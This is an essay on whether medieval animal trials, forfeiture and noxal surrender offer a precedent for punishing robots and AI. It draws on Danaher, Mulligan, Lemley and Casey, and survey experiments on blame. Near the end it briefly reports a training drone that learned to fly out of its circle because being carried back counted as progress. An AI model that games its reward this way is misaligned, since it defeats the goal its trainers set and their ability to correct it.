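# Medieval animal trials as a precedent for punishing robots and AI

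## The animal trials and how we know about them

From the Middle Ages until well into the eighteenth century, courts in parts of Europe put animals on trial. Secular judges had pigs hanged for killing children, and church judges summoned rats and weevils for eating crops. Lawyers who write about robots cite these trials when they ask whether a court could punish a machine, because the judges charged and sentenced offenders that were not human. Here, as in much of the legal literature, "robot" also covers AI software without a body. Some writers argue that a robot's victims might reasonably want it to be charged and sentenced too. The precedent's value depends partly on what those courts did, and the evidence for that is patchier than the retellings suggest.

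Most retellings go back to Evans's *The Criminal Prosecution and Capital Punishment of Animals* (1906). Evans collected cases that French, German and Italian scholars had already found, added more, and printed a number of the original court papers at the back. He attributed the trials to superstition, which he thought the clergy had encouraged, and he told them for effect. Readers can check his accounts against the court papers, several of which are plainer than his prose.

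### Two kinds of proceeding

Evans follows the legal historian Karl von Amira in dividing the cases into two kinds. Secular courts tried domestic animals, usually one at a time and most often pigs, for killing people, and put the guilty ones to death. Church courts proceeded against whole populations of vermin that were eating the crops, and tried to make them leave by pronouncing an anathema, a solemn curse. The cases were split this way partly because a sheriff could arrest a pig and hand it to the jailer, with no need for a summons, but nobody could arrest a swarm of locusts. That left the supernatural powers of the Church. Writers on the subject often call the anathema excommunication, but strictly that shuts a member out of the Church, and on the usual view animals had never been members.

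The distinction matters to anyone looking for a precedent for punishment. The secular courts imposed penalties for harm already done, which is retribution, or punishment that a wrongdoer deserves in proportion to the wrong. The church cases were meant to prevent further harm. Carlo d'Addosio, an earlier collector of the trials, had called the church cases civil suits, but Evans objects that nobody was claiming damages; the farmers wanted the insects gone. The distinction is not absolute, since Evans says it was customary to catch a few of the culprits and kill them in front of the court while the curse was read.

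### Pigs before the secular courts

The sow of Falaise, in Normandy, is the case later writers most like to retell. In Evans's version, the sow tore the face and arms of a child, who died, in 1386. The tribunal sentenced the animal to be maimed in the head and forelegs and then hanged. Evans interprets the maiming, which matched the child's wounds, as an application of the *lex talionis*, or "an eye for an eye". The sow was dressed in a man's clothes, and the hangman carried out the sentence in the square near the city hall. He received new gloves at public expense as a sign that he came away with clean hands. A fresco on a wall of the Church of the Holy Trinity showed the scene until it was whitewashed in about 1820.

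The original document is a receipt dated 9 January 1386, in which the hangman acknowledges ten sous and ten deniers for dragging and hanging a sow about three years old, which had eaten the face of a baby of about three months in its cradle, and a further ten sous for a new glove. The receipt doesn't mention clothes or maiming. According to The Independent's *From feral hogs to the sow of Falaise*, historians know nothing else about the execution. The extra details may come from descriptions of the fresco, which is lost and of which no copy exists. The picture at the front of Evans's book is a later reconstruction, from a French work whose illustrations he calls "more or less fancy sketches". Girgen (2003), in *The Historical and Contemporary Prosecution and Punishment of Animals*, wonders whether the townspeople dressed the sow up to mock it or to make it seem more human, though the clothing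 may have no better source than the lost painting.

Other French records also list routine expenses. At Meulan in 1403, an official claimed six sols for keeping a sow in jail, fifty-four for an executioner who came from Paris, and six for the carriage to the gallows. At Pont-de-l'Arche in 1408, the jailer charged two deniers a day to feed a pig, the same as for a man. *Criminalising Animals in Medieval France* (MacGregor, 2019) is based on execution records of this sort. The records show that officials paid for the killing of animals through the ordinary channels of justice, but not why they did so. They also do not always show that a trial came first.

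Evans prints a much fuller record of one case. On 10 January 1457 a judge at Savigny, in Burgundy, heard that a sow had killed a five-year-old boy, Jehan Martin, shortly before Christmas. He sentenced the sow to hang by the hind feet from a tree. He spared its six piglets, which had blood on them, because he found no proof that they had eaten any part of the boy. He was willing to return them to their owner, Jehan Bailly, if Bailly gave security to bring them back should such proof turn up. Bailly refused and wanted nothing to do with them, so about three weeks later the judge awarded them, as ownerless goods, to the lady of the manor.

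Evans describes this case as a prosecution of a sow and six accomplices. In the court record, though, the defendant is Bailly, the sow's owner, so on paper, at least, the trial was also a proceeding against a man about his property. The prosecutor brought the case against Bailly and blamed him for the boy's death. The judge asked him three times whether he had anything to say against the execution, and he did not. The judge then declared the sow confiscated to the lady's justice, and only after that ordered its execution.

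Even so, the Savigny judge did ask what each animal had done, and courts occasionally asked about the animal's will as well. Many of the secular cases concern sex between a person and an animal rather than killing, and the courts normally put both to death. In 1750, at Vanvres near Paris, the court sentenced the man to death but freed the she-ass because it found that she had suffered violence and had not taken part of her own free will. The parish priest and the leading villagers had signed a certificate of her good character. If Evans's source is sound, the court was looking for culpability in the animal, which is the lawyers' term for the state of mind (intention, recklessness or gross negligence) that makes an agent deserve blame for a harm.

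Judges rarely gave reasons for hanging a pig. A judge at Clermont-lez-Montcornet did in 1494, after hearing sworn evidence about a child's death from three people, including the child's mother. His reasons were his horror at the crime and the need to make an example. The second sounds like deterrence, which means preventing harm by making the agent, or others, expect a penalty for it, but he did not say whether the example was meant for other pigs or for their keepers.

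### Vermin before the church courts

According to Girgen, church cases tended to follow a set course. After farmers complained, the judge sent someone to inspect the damage and ordered public prayers and processions. If the pests stayed, he summoned them to court and appointed a lawyer to speak for them. They usually lost by default because they did not appear. The judge then gave them a short time to leave, often six days, and pronounced the anathema if they stayed.

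The most famous defence is the one that Bartholomew Chassenée, a French jurist born in 1480, supposedly made for the rats of Autun. The magistrates accused the rats of eating the province's barley. The bishop's deputy, who had jurisdiction in such matters, summoned the rats and appointed Chassenée as their counsel. When no rats appeared, Chassenée argued that a single summons could not have reached them all because they lived scattered across many villages. The court agreed and had the priests read a second summons from the pulpit of every parish where the rats lived.

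When the rats again failed to appear, Chassenée argued that the journey was long, difficult and, above all, dangerous, since cats lay in wait along every road. He may have been joking, but the argument rested on a respectable legal principle that a person summoned to court may refuse to go if he cannot get there safely. In 1540, Chassenée was presiding over the high court of Provence as it considered the destruction of the Waldensians, a group of Christians whom the Church held to be heretics. A colleague is said to have reminded him of the rats and asked whether these people should not have a hearing too. Chassenée obtained an order from the king granting them one, but died before it could help them.

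It is hard to judge how much of the Autun story happened. Evans opens it with "It is said". His source is an 1820 report by the French scholar Berriat-Saint-Prix, who relied on the magistrate Jacques-Auguste de Thou, and the report contains no verdict. Later writers drop the caution; Girgen dates the case to 1522 and tells it as fact. Chassenée was certainly interested in the subject, because he wrote a treatise on the excommunication of insects, first printed in 1531.

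The same kind of argument is better documented at Stelvio, in the Alps, where villagers complained in 1519 that damage by field-mice would leave them unable to pay their rents. Counsel for the mice asked that, if the mice had to leave, they be given somewhere else to live and protection from dogs and cats on the way. The text of the judgment survives. The judge ordered the mice out within fourteen days and granted a safe-conduct of the same length to any that were pregnant or too young to travel.

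Weevils attacked the vineyards of Saint-Julien in 1545 and again a generation later. Their lawyer cited the Book of Genesis, arguing that God had made animals before people and had given them every green herb for food, so the weevils had the older claim to the vines. The townspeople offered the insects a separate piece of land. The lawyer rejected it as barren, and the judge appointed experts to inspect it. His decision is unknown because rodents or insects destroyed the last page of the record.

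### The reliability of the record

Evans ends with a chronological list of 191 entries. The first concerns moles in the valley of Aosta in 824, and the last concerns a dog that a Swiss court condemned to death in 1906 for helping two men rob and kill a third. Many of the others concern pigs, mares, cows, asses, locusts and weevils. The list also includes dolphins at Marseilles, turtle-doves in Canada, and a cock that the magistrates of Basel burned in 1474 for laying an egg.

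The trials are usually called "medieval", but only 56 of the entries, fewer than a third, date from before 1500, while 113 date from the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries. The Autun, Stelvio and Saint-Julien cases, for example, came after the medieval period, unlike those at Falaise and Savigny. Sykes (2011), in *Human Drama, Animal Trials*, repeats Evans's warning that medieval courts kept poor registers and many archives have been lost, so the later centuries may stand out only because more of their records survive. "Late medieval and early modern" would be a safer but clumsier label.

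The list is also an unreliable count of trials. It includes the rats of Autun twice, as stated in a footnote, and probably a beetle case at Bern twice as well. Its entry for a goat in Paris in 1482 comes from Victor Hugo's novel *Notre-Dame de Paris*. Some entries do not identify the animal. Others record a curse rather than a court case. For example, Saint Bernard is supposed to have cursed flies at Foigny, which lay dead the next day, probably after a frost. Evans left out the oldest stories, such as the storks that a saint cursed at Avignon in 666, because they come from legends of the saints, and Girgen agrees that they are doubtful. But Evans included two dogs and a cock from Britain, and later research has found no evidence of any animal trial in the British Isles. He could also be careless with details. His main text gives the age of a girl killed by a pig near Chartres in 1499 as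 five and a half, but the court record he prints gives it as one and a half.

Animal trials did take place. Sentences and hangmen's receipts survive, researchers still find new ones in archives, and The Independent puts the number of known trials at more than 200. The larger problem is that, as Sykes points out, most of what English-speaking scholars know about the subject comes from Evans. Ten law articles that repeat a striking detail may therefore all rely on one source.

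### Forfeiture without a trial

The law could also deal with a killer animal without trying it, by taking it from its owner. In England this was called deodand, from the Latin for "to be given to God". An animal or thing that had caused a death was forfeit to the Crown, though the owner usually paid a fine equal to its value instead. What was forfeit depended on physical cause. If a moving cart ran over a man, the whole cart was forfeit because its momentum had helped to kill him, but if a shaft fell on him, only the shaft was forfeit. In Maryland in 1637, a jury declared a tree forfeit because it had fallen on a planter. Deodands lasted in England until the reign of Queen Victoria.

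Noxal surrender, a term from Roman law, is a different arrangement with a similar effect. The owner hands the animal or object that did the harm to the victim or the victim's family. Evans describes the practice without using the name. Under an old municipal law of Schleswig, a builder whose timber killed someone could pay a fine of nine marks or give the timber to the dead person's kin. If he built it into a house anyway, the owner had to atone with the whole house.

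In both arrangements the owner bears the loss, and nobody has to suppose that the ox or the tree did anything wrong. An animal trial requires charging the animal and finding it guilty, and the owner's loss is a side effect. As in the first two arrangements, a court today could take a dangerous robot from its owner without deciding whether a robot can deserve punishment.

William Blackstone, the eighteenth-century authority on English law, thought the forfeiture of a deodand partly punished owners for negligence. Evans objects that most owners were innocent, and that quite often the owner was the person who had died. He thinks its real purpose was to atone for the taking of a life, which would make deodand more like the animal trials than its effects suggest.

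Courts mixed punishment of animals with financial penalties for their owners. Under a Burgundian custom, an ox or horse that had killed someone went to the local lord, who sold it for his own profit, while less valuable animals were hanged by the hind feet, as the sow of Savigny was. In the Chartres case of 1499, the court hanged the pig and fined the couple who owned it eighteen francs. Evans insists that they were fined for neglecting the child in their care, not for owning the pig. His general rule that the law held the owner blameless is hard to reconcile with the Savigny record, in which the prosecutor directly blamed the sow's owner, Bailly.

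### Objections at the time

The obvious objection to animal trials, that an animal cannot commit a wrong because it lacks understanding, was already a maxim among medieval jurists. Evans reports that Thomas Aquinas, the leading theologian of the thirteenth century, endorsed it. Aquinas addressed the matter by asking whether it is lawful to curse creatures that lack reason. He held that a curse makes sense only against a being that can understand it, or against a thing because of its connection with such a being, as when God curses the earth that people live from. Cursing animals as instruments of God is blasphemy, he argued, and cursing them simply as animals is pointless and therefore unlawful.

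Aquinas was writing about curses, so his argument bears directly on the church courts and only indirectly on the hanging of pigs, though the maxim about understanding applies to both. He made an exception that allowed people to curse animals acting as agents of the devil. Chassenée relied on this exception, explaining that the anathema should strike, by inference, at the devil who was using the animals and not at the animals themselves. The French jurist Ayrault, who had often seen courts put animals to death, later protested against the proceedings. Sykes notes that at least one writer of the period denied that animals were legal persons (entities that can hold rights and duties in law) and concluded that no court had jurisdiction over them. The courts continued to try animals despite such objections, and most of the cases on Evans's list date from more than two hundred years after Aquinas's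 death.

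## The retribution gap and the case for punishing the robot

The medieval objection to animal trials was that a creature without understanding cannot commit a wrong. This applies to robots at least as well as to pigs. In *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016), the legal philosopher John Danaher largely accepts the objection for robots, but he worries that people hurt by a robot will still want somebody punished, and that often nobody will deserve it.

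### Danaher's argument

Danaher is concerned with robots that can do many things in varied surroundings without a person directing them. This excludes remotely piloted drones, because the pilot is responsible for what the drone does. With a human wrongdoer, cause, blame and penalty usually go together. For example, a drunk driver who hits a pedestrian causes the injury, deserves blame for it, and has to pay compensation and perhaps go to prison. An autonomous robot can cause an injury without deserving blame, and if its makers could not have expected what it did, they may not deserve blame either. The result is a liability gap, in which nobody is legally responsible for the harm.

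When no one can be made to pay for the harm a robot causes, there is a compensation gap, which Danaher thinks lawmakers can fill. A victim who sues usually has to show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care, and many courts ask whether the defendant could have foreseen the injury. A manufacturer may be unable to foresee what a robot will do once it has learned from its surroundings. But the law can make the manufacturer pay regardless of fault (strict liability), make one party answer for another, as employers do for employees (vicarious liability), or pay victims out of an insurance fund. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) note in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* that the European Union applies strict liability to AI products released from 9 December 2026.

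Such measures do nothing for a wish for retribution. Compensation can come from someone who did nothing wrong, but deserved punishment cannot fall on such a person. Danaher's argument for a retribution gap has six steps:

1. When an agent causes a morally harmful outcome, people want to blame and punish that agent, or whoever they think is responsible for it, and many philosophers hold that they are right to.
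2. As robots spread, they will cause more outcomes of this kind.
3. People will therefore want retribution against robots, or against the companies and programmers behind them.
4. Neither the robots nor the people behind them will be fitting targets for it.
5. If people look for a fitting target and there is none, there is a retribution gap.
6. The spread of robots will therefore open a retribution gap.

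He relies on psychology for the first step. People readily see agency where there is none, every known society punishes, and people in experiments will give up money to punish someone who breaks a group's norms. They also tend to match the penalty to the wrong and to the offender's blameworthiness, even when they say they favour deterrence. He treats the second step as close to obvious. A robot in a German car plant killed a worker in 2015, and machines will cause more harm in total if they take over more of what people do, even if they are safer than people.

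The argument depends mostly on the fourth step. Danaher doubts that robots can be culpable, because they may not have beliefs and intentions in the sense that culpability requires. A program can pursue a goal very effectively through a process in which nothing corresponds to an intention. He adds that blaming a non-human agent rarely satisfies people. After the financial crisis of 2008, the public wanted individual bankers punished, not only their banks. Manufacturers and programmers neither intend nor recklessly risk behaviour that the robot has learned for itself, and in a large team, each member's share of any remaining blame would be far too small to match the gravity of the harm. Danaher accepts that blame may sometimes be appropriate, since a simple robot might have only a few makers, one of them plainly at fault.

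A strict retributivist could object to the fifth step. If nobody deserves punishment, nobody is escaping a punishment they deserve, so there is no gap in justice. Danaher concedes this. The gap he describes is between the punishment people will want and the punishment that would be justified, so it depends on how people actually react.

People might blame the machine itself, as Basil Fawlty, the hotel owner in a British television comedy, does when he thrashes his broken-down car with a branch. If they are happy to do so, perhaps no desire for retribution goes unmet. Danaher replies that such people have only tricked themselves into thinking they have found a culprit, and that the trick will not always work. Studies suggest that people blame a robot more when it looks human, and a driverless car doesn't need to look human. Another proposal would make senior managers answer for their robots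 as commanders answer for their troops. Danaher thinks this might work but could punish the undeserving. He cites the Japanese general Yamashita, whom the United States executed for the crimes of soldiers with whom he had lost contact.

Danaher warns that an unmet desire for retribution may lead people to look for scapegoats or weaken their respect for the law. He also suggests that it may make people more willing to listen to opponents of retributive punishment. He does not recommend punishing robots, and he does not discuss the animal trials, though a footnote suggests that the rules on liability for animals might help to close the compensation gap. Other writers have looked to the trials for an answer to the problem he describes.

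### Whether people want machines punished

Danaher's first and third steps are predictions that experiments can test. The early experiments measured blame. In a 2006 study that Danaher cites, Kim and Hinds found that people held a delivery robot more responsible when it had more autonomy, and blamed it less when it explained what it was doing. In a later experiment, a humanoid robot called Robovie wrongly scored a scavenger hunt, denying participants a $20 prize. In interviews, 65 per cent of them said the robot was at least partly to blame, according to the University of Washington's *Robots fighting wars could be blamed for mistakes on the battlefield* (2012).

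In *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*, Lima, Cha and colleagues (2020) asked 3,315 people in the United States directly about punishment. Participants read a short account of a harm in medicine or war caused by an AI program, a robot or a human being, which acted either under supervision or on its own. On a four-point scale, their wish to punish averaged 1.42 for the machines and 2.41 for the humans. They thought the machines were hardly aware of what they had done (0.54, against 1.92 for the humans). A smaller replication, with 244 people chosen to match the population, gave similar results.

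The same participants doubted that the punishment would achieve much. On a five-point scale with zero as its midpoint, they rated its prospects at −0.89 for retribution and −0.75 for deterring the machine. Only reform was rated positively, at 0.55. They also opposed letting machines own assets or have physical independence, and it is hard to see how a court could fine or imprison a machine without these. Lima and colleagues take this as support for Danaher, since people want a punishment that they themselves think futile. But the findings fit the first step of his argument imperfectly. Participants who expected only reform may have understood "punish" to mean something like "correct". Participants also wanted the manufacturer, the user and the other people involved punished, not just the machine.

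Survey answers may differ from what people do when a machine has wronged them. Ungless, Horne and Ross (2025), in *Till I can get my satisfaction*, describe a 2004 experiment in which a computer split a shared fund unfairly. Participants gave up some of their own reward so that the computer would get less, and admitted afterwards that money means nothing to a computer. Lee, Ruijten and colleagues (2021), in *People May Punish, Not Blame, Robots*, found that people who dealt with an offending robot through online video were sometimes willing to punish it, but those who met it in a laboratory would neither blame nor punish it.

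The newest experiments have returned to the question of blame, and their results differ on how much of it people assign to the machine. In the first study of *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants judged only two agents after a harm, an AI system and its human user. They rated the AI as more of a cause, more blameworthy and better able to foresee the outcome. The average foresight rating was 67.9 for the AI and 38.1 for the user.

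Nguyen and colleagues asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in two cases each, drawn from four, and to divide the fault between the victim, the user, the company that deployed the AI, and the AI itself. Of the 190 who passed the attention checks in both cases, 36 per cent gave the AI some of the fault at least once. Participants faulted the AI much more often when the company had helped to cause the harm, as in a case about a leaked manuscript (40 per cent of answers), than when it had not, as in one about a harmful weight-loss plan (under 10 per cent). Their answers depended little on how far they saw everyday AI systems as having minds.

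The researchers then told all the participants that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and asked them to divide the fault again. One participant had given 10 per cent to the victim, 40 to the company, 35 to the user and 15 to the AI. The second time, the victim got 25 per cent, the company 30 and the user 45. If the company ought to absorb all of the AI's share, the victim or the user was given too much in 73 per cent of the answers that had blamed the AI. If everyone's share ought to grow in proportion, the figure is 27 per cent. The experiment concerned compensation, so it does not measure a desire for retribution. It does support one part of Danaher's third step, the claim that people who cannot blame the robot will blame someone else, although he expected them to blame the manufacturer, not the victim.

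The experiments show a desire to blame and punish machines, but a weaker one than people feel towards human offenders. Most of the mock jurors never blamed the AI. Ungless and colleagues complain that researchers have hardly studied what the public would accept as punishment for an AI. They warn of a "satisfaction gap" if the law's response leaves victims dissatisfied.

### Mulligan's case for revenge

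In *Revenge against Robots* (2018), Brooklyn Law School professor Mulligan treats satisfying victims as the whole purpose of punishment. She asks the reader to imagine a society in which a charity pays accident victims at once and in full. A driver injures a pedestrian, the charity pays, and the driver never thinks of it again. The pedestrian has lost no money but may still feel wronged. Mulligan argues that the pedestrian lacks satisfaction, by which she means regaining the standing and power that the wrong took away, in the eyes of the victim, the wrongdoer or other people.

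On this account, revenge is a means to satisfaction, and it differs from retribution because it serves the victim's desire. An apology may also satisfy the victim, as may a court's public finding that the victim was in the right, which is why some people sue for a token sum. Duellists often fired without hitting anyone and still had their honour restored.

She then asks who could give satisfaction to the victim of a robot. In her example, a gardening robot that can learn new behaviour starts breaking the ground-floor windows of an apartment building when it should be pruning the bushes. Other robots of the same make don't do this, and its programmers cannot explain it. The windows would not have been broken without the programmers, but the same is true of thousands of other people and events. The programmers are not the proximate cause, the legal term for a cause close enough to the harm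 for the law to attach responsibility to it. She says the robot is the best answer to what proximately caused the damage. In this respect learning robots are "much like animals", which are influenced by training but cause their own acts. Anger at the robot is then no more mistaken than anger at a dog for biting the postman. Even if a court orders the manufacturer to pay for the glass, the victim cannot choose to feel satisfied by the payment.

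The example suits a robot that has gone wrong on its own. Mulligan accepts that people may reasonably blame the developer if many devices make the same error, so her argument is weaker for software that behaves the same way for all users.

Mulligan thinks the question of whether a robot can deserve punishment can stay open. Philosophers have not settled what free will is or whether people have it. If it means only that an agent did what it "intended" and nothing outside forced it, then many animals and autonomous robots have free will almost as much as people do. If blame requires an understanding of one's acts, people often cannot explain theirs either. She ends by arguing that a robot is either as blameworthy as a person or, like a rock, deserves nothing, good or bad. Either way, its moral status gives no one a reason to spare it, and because it feels no pain, there is less reason for mercy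 than with an animal.

The dilemma removes an objection to punishing robots but gives no reason to punish them. Mulligan acknowledges this and says people should punish robots if doing so turns out to benefit the victims.

She relies on the animal trials less than her subject suggests. She cites Evans once, in a footnote, for the fact that people took legal action against animals and objects for centuries. In the same note, she cites "Rats, Pigs, and Statues on Trial" (1994), an article by the law professor Paul Schiff Berman, for the division between secular and church courts. Berman's idea that a court's proceedings create a shared account of what happened matters more to her. She also cites him for Aquinas's objection, which she is trying to get around.

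She draws the penalties from forfeiture. A court could take the robot from its owner or, as with later deodands, let the owner keep it and pay its value. Noxal surrender might be best, because a victim who received the robot by order of law could use it or take it into a field and hit it with a baseball bat. If losing the robot would be too hard on the owner, a court could have someone examine its code, or wipe its memory so that it had to learn again. The medieval practices she finds most useful therefore did not require a court to find the animal guilty. She wants to add the public judgment, which a trial provided, that the victim had suffered a wrong.

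### Whether revenge satisfies

Mulligan cites two sets of experiments on revenge, and neither gives her clear support. In *The Paradoxical Consequences of Revenge* (2008), Carlsmith, Wilson and Gilbert had students play an investment game for small sums. A computer program posing as a player urged the others to cooperate and then cheated them. Of the 15 students who could then pay to reduce the cheat's winnings, 14 did. This group's mood averaged 3.52 on a seven-point scale, against 4.79 for students who had no chance to punish. Ten minutes later, they were also thinking about the cheat more. Yet all of them believed they would have felt worse without the chance to punish.

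In another of the experiments, some students watched a fellow player impose the penalty. Their mood (4.33) was better than that of students who could punish (3.74), but no better than that of students who saw no punishment (4.58). On these results, a victim who attacked the robot with a baseball bat would feel worse than if it had gone unpunished, and a victim who watched a court destroy it would feel about the same. But the groups were small, and losing a few dollars to a stranger is a minor wrong. Other research has found some pleasure in revenge. In an experiment described in the magazine The Psychologist, people showed signs of a better mood after choosing to retaliate against a player who had provoked them than after punishing one who had done nothing to them.

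The students in the investment game punished anonymously and heard nothing back from the cheat. Gollwitzer, Meder and Schmitt tested whether a reply makes a difference in *What gives victims satisfaction when they seek revenge?* (2011). In the last of their experiments, which Jarrett describes in *What makes revenge sweet?* (2011), students solved anagrams with an unseen partner, who did half the work and then claimed most of the raffle tickets the pair had won. The students could take away some of the partner's tickets. Those who did were more satisfied than those who did not, but only if the partner sent a message showing that he or she understood why. Funk, McGeer and Gollwitzer likewise found in *Get the Message* (2014) that victims' satisfaction depended on the offender's response.

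This is a difficulty for Mulligan, because a robot may be unable to understand why it is being punished. She sees the problem and proposes that a court or the public supply the recognition instead. But the students got their message from the offender, and a judge's statement may not have the same effect. In *Revenge Enables Reconciliation*, Fischer, Twardawski and colleagues compared messages that restored victims' sense of power with messages in which the offender showed a change of moral outlook. Both helped, but the change of outlook helped more. They conclude that restoring a victim's power and status, which is what Mulligan means by satisfaction, does not seem to be enough.

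A chatbot could easily produce the right message, but a victim might not believe it. Although the robot in Lee and colleagues' study did admit its wrongdoing, the study examined people's willingness to punish it, not how they felt afterwards. It is also uncertain how far any of this applies outside the laboratory. *The Psychosocial and Contextual Predictors of Revenge Desire and Attitudes*, a review of research on real crime victims, covers only one study of whether the offender's acknowledgement matters. That study found no effect on the victims' desire for revenge, though it measured this several years after the crime.

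### Proposals for criminal liability

Other lawyers have asked whether ordinary criminal law could convict an AI system. Gabriel Hallevy, who published an influential article on this in 2010, thinks it could. As Ungless and colleagues summarise his argument, the law already punishes corporations, which have no bodies, by adapting penalties designed for people, and it could do the same for AI. The death penalty would become deletion, and community service would become work for the public good. Hallevy writes that the models of criminal liability already exist, and asks, "What else is needed?" Critics have called these substitutes poorly thought out. People may not regard deletion as a harm, in which case it would hardly satisfy them as a punishment.

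Ryan Abbott and Alexander Sarch, in "Punishing Artificial Intelligence", are more cautious. They allow that convicting an AI system could express condemnation and deter people from developing similar products, even if the machine itself fears nothing. But they conclude that the drawbacks are too great, partly because a conviction would encourage people to think of AI as more human and more capable than it is. They would instead hold a designated "responsible person" liable for an AI system's crimes.

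As Ungless and colleagues present them, neither proposal relies on the animal trials; Hallevy's precedent is the corporation. Their review brings in the trials by citing Watson, who argues that medieval judges tried animals only when they had no other satisfactory option. That reading is close to Mulligan's. The review's main doubt about a responsible person, that victims may get no satisfaction from seeing a human stand in for the machine, is also close to Mulligan's view. To find out, Lima and colleagues suggest testing whether people who have seen the manufacturer punished still want to punish the robot.

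## The case against punishing robots

Mulligan's argument for punishing robots depends on what the punishment does for the victim, whereas Lemley and Casey (2019), in *Remedies for Robots*, consider its effect on the robot. They discuss civil remedies, such as damages or court orders for someone who has been wronged, and leave criminal law aside. They argue that most penalties work on people through fears and habits that robots lack. As machines take over more human work, Lemley and Casey want courts to focus less on finding moral fault and more on making somebody pay for the harm.

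### How a penalty reaches a robot

People obey the law partly because they fear prison and partly because they think they ought to. A robot has neither reason unless its programming supplies a substitute. Lemley and Casey describe two ways to do this, using the example of a car at a red light. A programmer can write a flat rule that the car never enters a junction on red, but then it will stay put even if a truck is about to hit it. Or the programmer can assign a penalty to running the light, which the program weighs against the benefits. Flat rules need more exceptions than anyone can list, so Lemley and Casey expect most robots to work with penalties. Such a robot behaves like the "bad man" whom the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes imagined in 1897, who cares about the law only because of what will happen to him if he breaks it.

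A fine deters a robot only if the robot's calculations take money into account. It might deter a share-trading program that maximises profit. But no fine is large enough to deter a parole program designed to minimise reoffending, or a surgical robot designed to maximise successful operations, if its calculations don't include money.

In practice the company pays the fine and has to change the robot. Lemley and Casey think this can work, but that it could fail in several ways. The designer, the firm that trained the robot, the owner and the user may each expect one of the others to pay. Programmers may ignore the legal department. Lost sales may outweigh any damages, since few people would buy a car they knew would sacrifice its driver to save a pedestrian. And a robot that keeps learning may reach its goal by a route that nobody thought to penalize.

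The article opens with a robot of this last kind. Engineers were training a drone to fly towards the centre of a circle. Whenever it strayed outside, they switched it off and carried it back in. After a while, the drone began to turn away from the centre and leave the circle when it neared the edge, because leaving had reliably brought it closer to the centre. A person would see being switched off and carried away as a penalty, but it worked as a reward in the drone's training.

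### Setting the size of the penalty

Suppose that a robot's program does take account of penalties. The penalty then has to be the right size, and the economist Gary Becker's theory of deterrence supplies a rule:

chance of detection × penalty = harm

The penalty should equal the harm if courts catch every offence and be twice the harm if they catch half, because an offender who expects to escape half the time will discount the penalty by half.

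A hypothetical delivery robot can take a short route or a detour that costs $15 more. On the short route it has a one-in-a-thousand chance of doing $10,000 of damage, an average of $10 a trip. Courts trace half of these accidents to the robot, so the rule sets the penalty at $20,000. The expected penalty per trip is 1/1,000 × 1/2 × $20,000, or $10, which equals the average harm. The robot therefore takes the short route, which is the right choice on this reckoning because the detour would cost $15 to prevent an average of $10 of damage.

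Now suppose that juries, angry at the robot, start adding $20,000 in punitive damages, which are meant to punish the defendant rather than compensate for a loss. Once the programmers enter the new total, the expected penalty rises to $20 and the robot takes the detour, leaving everyone together $5 worse off on each trip. A total penalty of only $10,000 would cause the opposite mistake. The expected penalty would be $5, so the robot would take the short route even if the detour cost $6.

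The correct penalty in this example is already twice the victim's loss, and a court might well have to call the second half punitive damages. Lemley and Casey object to whatever a jury adds beyond the correct penalty. They argue that if victims are getting too little for their injuries, courts should compensate them properly instead of multiplying the award.

Becker's rule can seem unfair when applied to people. A one-in-ten chance of ten years in prison may deter as well as a certain sentence of one year, but it treats a few offenders very harshly. Lemley and Casey think this matters less for robots, which nobody needs to treat equally and few people will pity. The greater difficulty is finding the numbers the rule requires. Nobody knows what share of the wrongs done by a new kind of robot goes unnoticed. Companies may also have reasons to hide these wrongs, for example if a parole program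 treats black prisoners more harshly than white prisoners in the same position. Programmers also have to predict the penalty before any jury has set it.

Jury awards can also distort a robot's choices. A program can weigh a risk to life against other costs only if someone writes a value for a life into the code, where a victim's lawyers may find it. American federal agencies generally value a life at about $6 million to $9 million, but juries have punished companies for making the same kind of calculation. If a jury awards extra damages because a robot treated deaths as a cost, and the company then adds those damages to that cost, the robot's choices move further from those the penalty was meant to produce. Lemley and Casey would take some of these decisions away from juries or limit what juries can award.

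The argument works against penalties that feed back into the robot's decisions, but not against smashing the robot for the victim's sake, regardless of how other robots behave afterwards.

### Punishment for its own sake

Lemley and Casey argue against punishing robots while discussing Mulligan, who, they say, half-jokingly suggests a right to punch a robot. They see a serious idea behind the joke, since much of the law of remedies, including its search for someone at fault, exists to make people feel better, and punishing can itself be a kind of compensation. They accept that punishing a robot may help its victim, but they call it socially wasteful and compare it to kicking a puppy that cannot understand why it is being hurt. A court cannot even pretend to be telling a robot that its act was wrong, as it can at least claim to do when it punishes a person.

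Punishing a robot is not much like kicking a puppy, which is wrong mainly because it hurts the puppy. On Mulligan's view, a robot feels no pain. The remaining objection is that punishing a robot is wasteful, which depends on whether it helps victims. Lemley and Casey offer no evidence on this, but several experiments on revenge suggest that punishing an offender who shows no understanding does little for victims.

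Lemley and Casey do not expect the public to agree with them. They ask whether there is any way "to make us stop", and suspect that human nature will prevent it. Danaher explains that legal scholars disagree about how fixed this part of human nature is. Paul Robinson and Robert Kurzban hold that most people have similar intuitions about which acts deserve punishment and how much, and that people lose trust in a legal system that ignores those intuitions. Their critics reply that such agreement is specific to particular communities and can change. If the critics are right, people might get used to accidents for which nobody is punished.

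### Fixing a robot or shutting it down

In a 2013 paper that Lemley and Casey quote, Peter Asaro, who writes on robots and the law, disputed the usual view that people who misbehave need punishing while machines need fixing. A learning machine acts to get the highest score from its utility function, the part of its program that ranks outcomes. A penalty lowers the score for some act, and an engineer can do the same by editing the code. Asaro calls punishing the machine "a clumsy, external way of modifying the utility function".

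If Asaro is right to equate punishing a robot with repairing it, the punishment cannot be retribution, since nobody repairs a machine because it deserves repair. But the two are equivalent only if the machine learns from the penalty. Mulligan would allow a victim to beat a robot with a baseball bat in a field, which does not modify the robot's utility function.

Instead of punishing a robot, a court could order it reprogrammed. Lemley and Casey point out that a reprogrammed robot will comply more reliably than a person would, and that a software update can reach machines already sold. But the robot will also comply literally, so a car programmed never to cross a double yellow line would not swerve across it to avoid a child. A program that has taught itself may be hard to correct at all. For example, a parole program barred from using race may rely on the street where a prisoner grew up,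 which is a proxy for race in a segregated city. Lemley and Casey would have courts specify the result they want and give the company time to test a solution.

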